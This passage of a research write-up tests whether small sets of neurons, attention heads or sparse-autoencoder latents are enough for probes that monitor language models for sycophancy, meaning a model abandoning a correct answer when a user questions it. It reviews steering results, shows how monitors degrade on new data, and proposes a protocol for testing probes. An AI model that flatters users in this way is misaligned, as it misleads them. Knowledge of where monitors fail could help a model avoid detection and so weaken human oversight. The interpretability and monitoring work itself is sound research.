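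About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Circuits built from the feed-forward layers' outputs needed about 100 times as many coordinates, which is evidence for studying neurons before the down-projection.

Researchers rarely test sets chosen by a probe for completeness, and these sets could easily fail if similar neurons outside them kept the behaviour going. The 200 neurons identified by Arora and colleagues pass this test on the sentences they used. But the task was subject-verb agreement, a choice between two verb forms in fixed sentence patterns, so we can infer little from the result about how many neurons a model needs to flatter a user.

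The number of neurons needed to produce a behaviour is different from the number needed to detect it. A classifier might need only one neuron to detect whether a subject is plural, even if the model uses 200 to choose the verb.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes even smaller groups, with nine neurons for the plural ending -s, nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying text from earlier in the prompt. It tests every subset of each group, but only on 100 prompts per group for which the full group had already proved necessary and sufficient, so the same neurons may not be enough on other prompts.

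### When the signal is in attention heads

A set of feed-forward neurons could be too small because the signal is elsewhere in the model. Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between tokens in different ways. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the form of flattery that Gao and colleagues tested, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user questions it. They trained probes on the residual stream, the feed-forward layers and each attention head of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

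They conclude that the signal is easiest to separate in the attention heads. Yet in Gemma, their best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and their best feed-forward probe 97.3%, so a monitor doesn't need attention heads to detect this kind of flattery. Their feed-forward probes appear to use the layers' outputs, which are weighted sums of the neurons' activations. Apart from any normalisation, a dense probe on the neurons could therefore make the same predictions. The experiment doesn't test whether a few dozen neurons would be enough.

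The probes may also have had an easy task. Accuracy was already high in early layers, and in the paper's example only the model that gives in begins by apologising. A few neurons that detect apologies might be enough for such examples but fail when the model changes its answer without apologising.

The heads did have an advantage in steering, where Genadi and colleagues pushed activations away from the probe's direction. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

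| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions. If so, Gemma abandoned about 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference too small to rely on. Llama abandoned about 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, which is much stronger evidence. Attention heads might therefore be a better choice for reducing flattery, even if feed-forward neurons are enough to detect it.

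### Enough on familiar data, but not on new data

A small set can match a dense probe on one dataset and fall behind on another. Tillman and Mossing tested this with sparse-autoencoder latents in GPT-4o. With the most training data, ten latents were competitive for detecting harassment, although about 1,000 worked best across their tasks. They also tested how well monitors trained on English text worked in other languages, and how well monitors transferred between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four comparisons, probes on latents did worse on the new data than ordinary probes that had scored the same on the kind of data used for training.

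Those latent probes used far more than ten latents, so a small number of inputs can't be the only cause of the loss. One possible reason is that latents are often specific to a language or a phrase, like the living-room latent that failed on French translations in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Computing a latent also requires reading the whole residual-stream vector, so reading ten latents takes more computation than reading ten neurons.

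The formula for correlated neurons can show how much a set's performance on new data depends on luck. Suppose each neuron has a gap of 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 with the others, and an even chance of losing its gap on new data. A set of ten neurons has an AUROC of 0.79 on familiar data, which will usually fall to between 0.56 and 0.74. A set of 50 starts at 0.85 and will usually fall to between 0.64 and 0.74. The larger set's AUROC on new data varies less, but it is still much lower than on familiar data.

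Adding neurons also can't help if the relation between activations and the label changes completely. Vankadaru and colleagues trained a detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the automatically generated question set. Its AUROC was 0.974 on those questions but only 0.59 on both exam sets, where detectors trained on the exam questions reached 0.86 and 0.79. For Meditron, a detector trained on one exam set had an AUROC of 0.51 on the other, no better than guessing.

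### How to test whether a set is enough

A single accuracy figure for one set of neurons can't distinguish these cases. A better test plots accuracy against the number of inputs for several kinds of probe:

1. Decide on the behaviour label, the tokens to read, the metric and the acceptable loss before looking at any results. Keep all responses to the same question together in either the training set or the test set.
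2. Train a dense probe on all the candidate neurons and tune its penalty on validation data. Also score simple alternatives, such as answer length and the question set an answer comes from.
3. For $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, choose $k$ neurons using only the training data, then train a new probe on them. Tune its penalty in the same way.
4. Do the same with many random sets of $k$ neurons, drawn from the same layers as the chosen ones.
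5. Run PCA on the training activations of all the candidate neurons and train a probe on the first $k$ components. Add a second version that uses labels to choose which $k$ components to keep, since a predictive component may have little variance.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on resampled training data. Use the validation results to pick the smallest $k$ that seems to be enough.
7. On the test set, compute a confidence interval for the difference between that probe and the dense one. The set is enough for this kind of data if the whole interval lies within the acceptable loss.
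8. Apply both probes, without retraining, to a new dataset. Report the AUROC and also the accuracy at the original cut-off, because a probe can still rank answers well when its cut-off no longer works.

Every component requires reading all the candidate neurons, so if components do better, the practical choice is between a small set of neurons and a probe that reads all the candidates.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
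|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons match the dense probe at small $k$, and random ones need many more | A few neurons are strong, and most others carry little | Use the chosen set |
| Chosen and random neurons both match it at small $k$ | The signal is common and redundant | Use any convenient set, but don't treat its members as special |
| Accuracy keeps rising up to hundreds of neurons | Many weak neurons each add something | Use the dense probe |
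| A few components match it, but the same number of neurons doesn't | The signal is spread over many neurons along a direction of high variance | Check whether the component tracks length or question type, then consider using it |
| Small sets beat the dense probe | The dense probe is overfitting | Strengthen its penalty and repeat the comparison |
| Every probe is accurate on combined data but weak within each dataset | The probes recognise the dataset | Balance the labels within each dataset |
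| The small set falls further than the dense probe on new data | The chosen neurons are specific to the training data | Add neurons or train on more varied data |
| Both probes fall to near chance on new data | The signal itself doesn't carry over | Collect labels from the new setting |

The resamples in step 6 can also give different neurons each time, as happened in Gemma 3 4B. If the accuracy curve stays the same, the set is still large enough for detection. If accuracy varies too, there are too few training examples to choose neurons reliably, and a larger set of neurons or more labelled examples would be safer.
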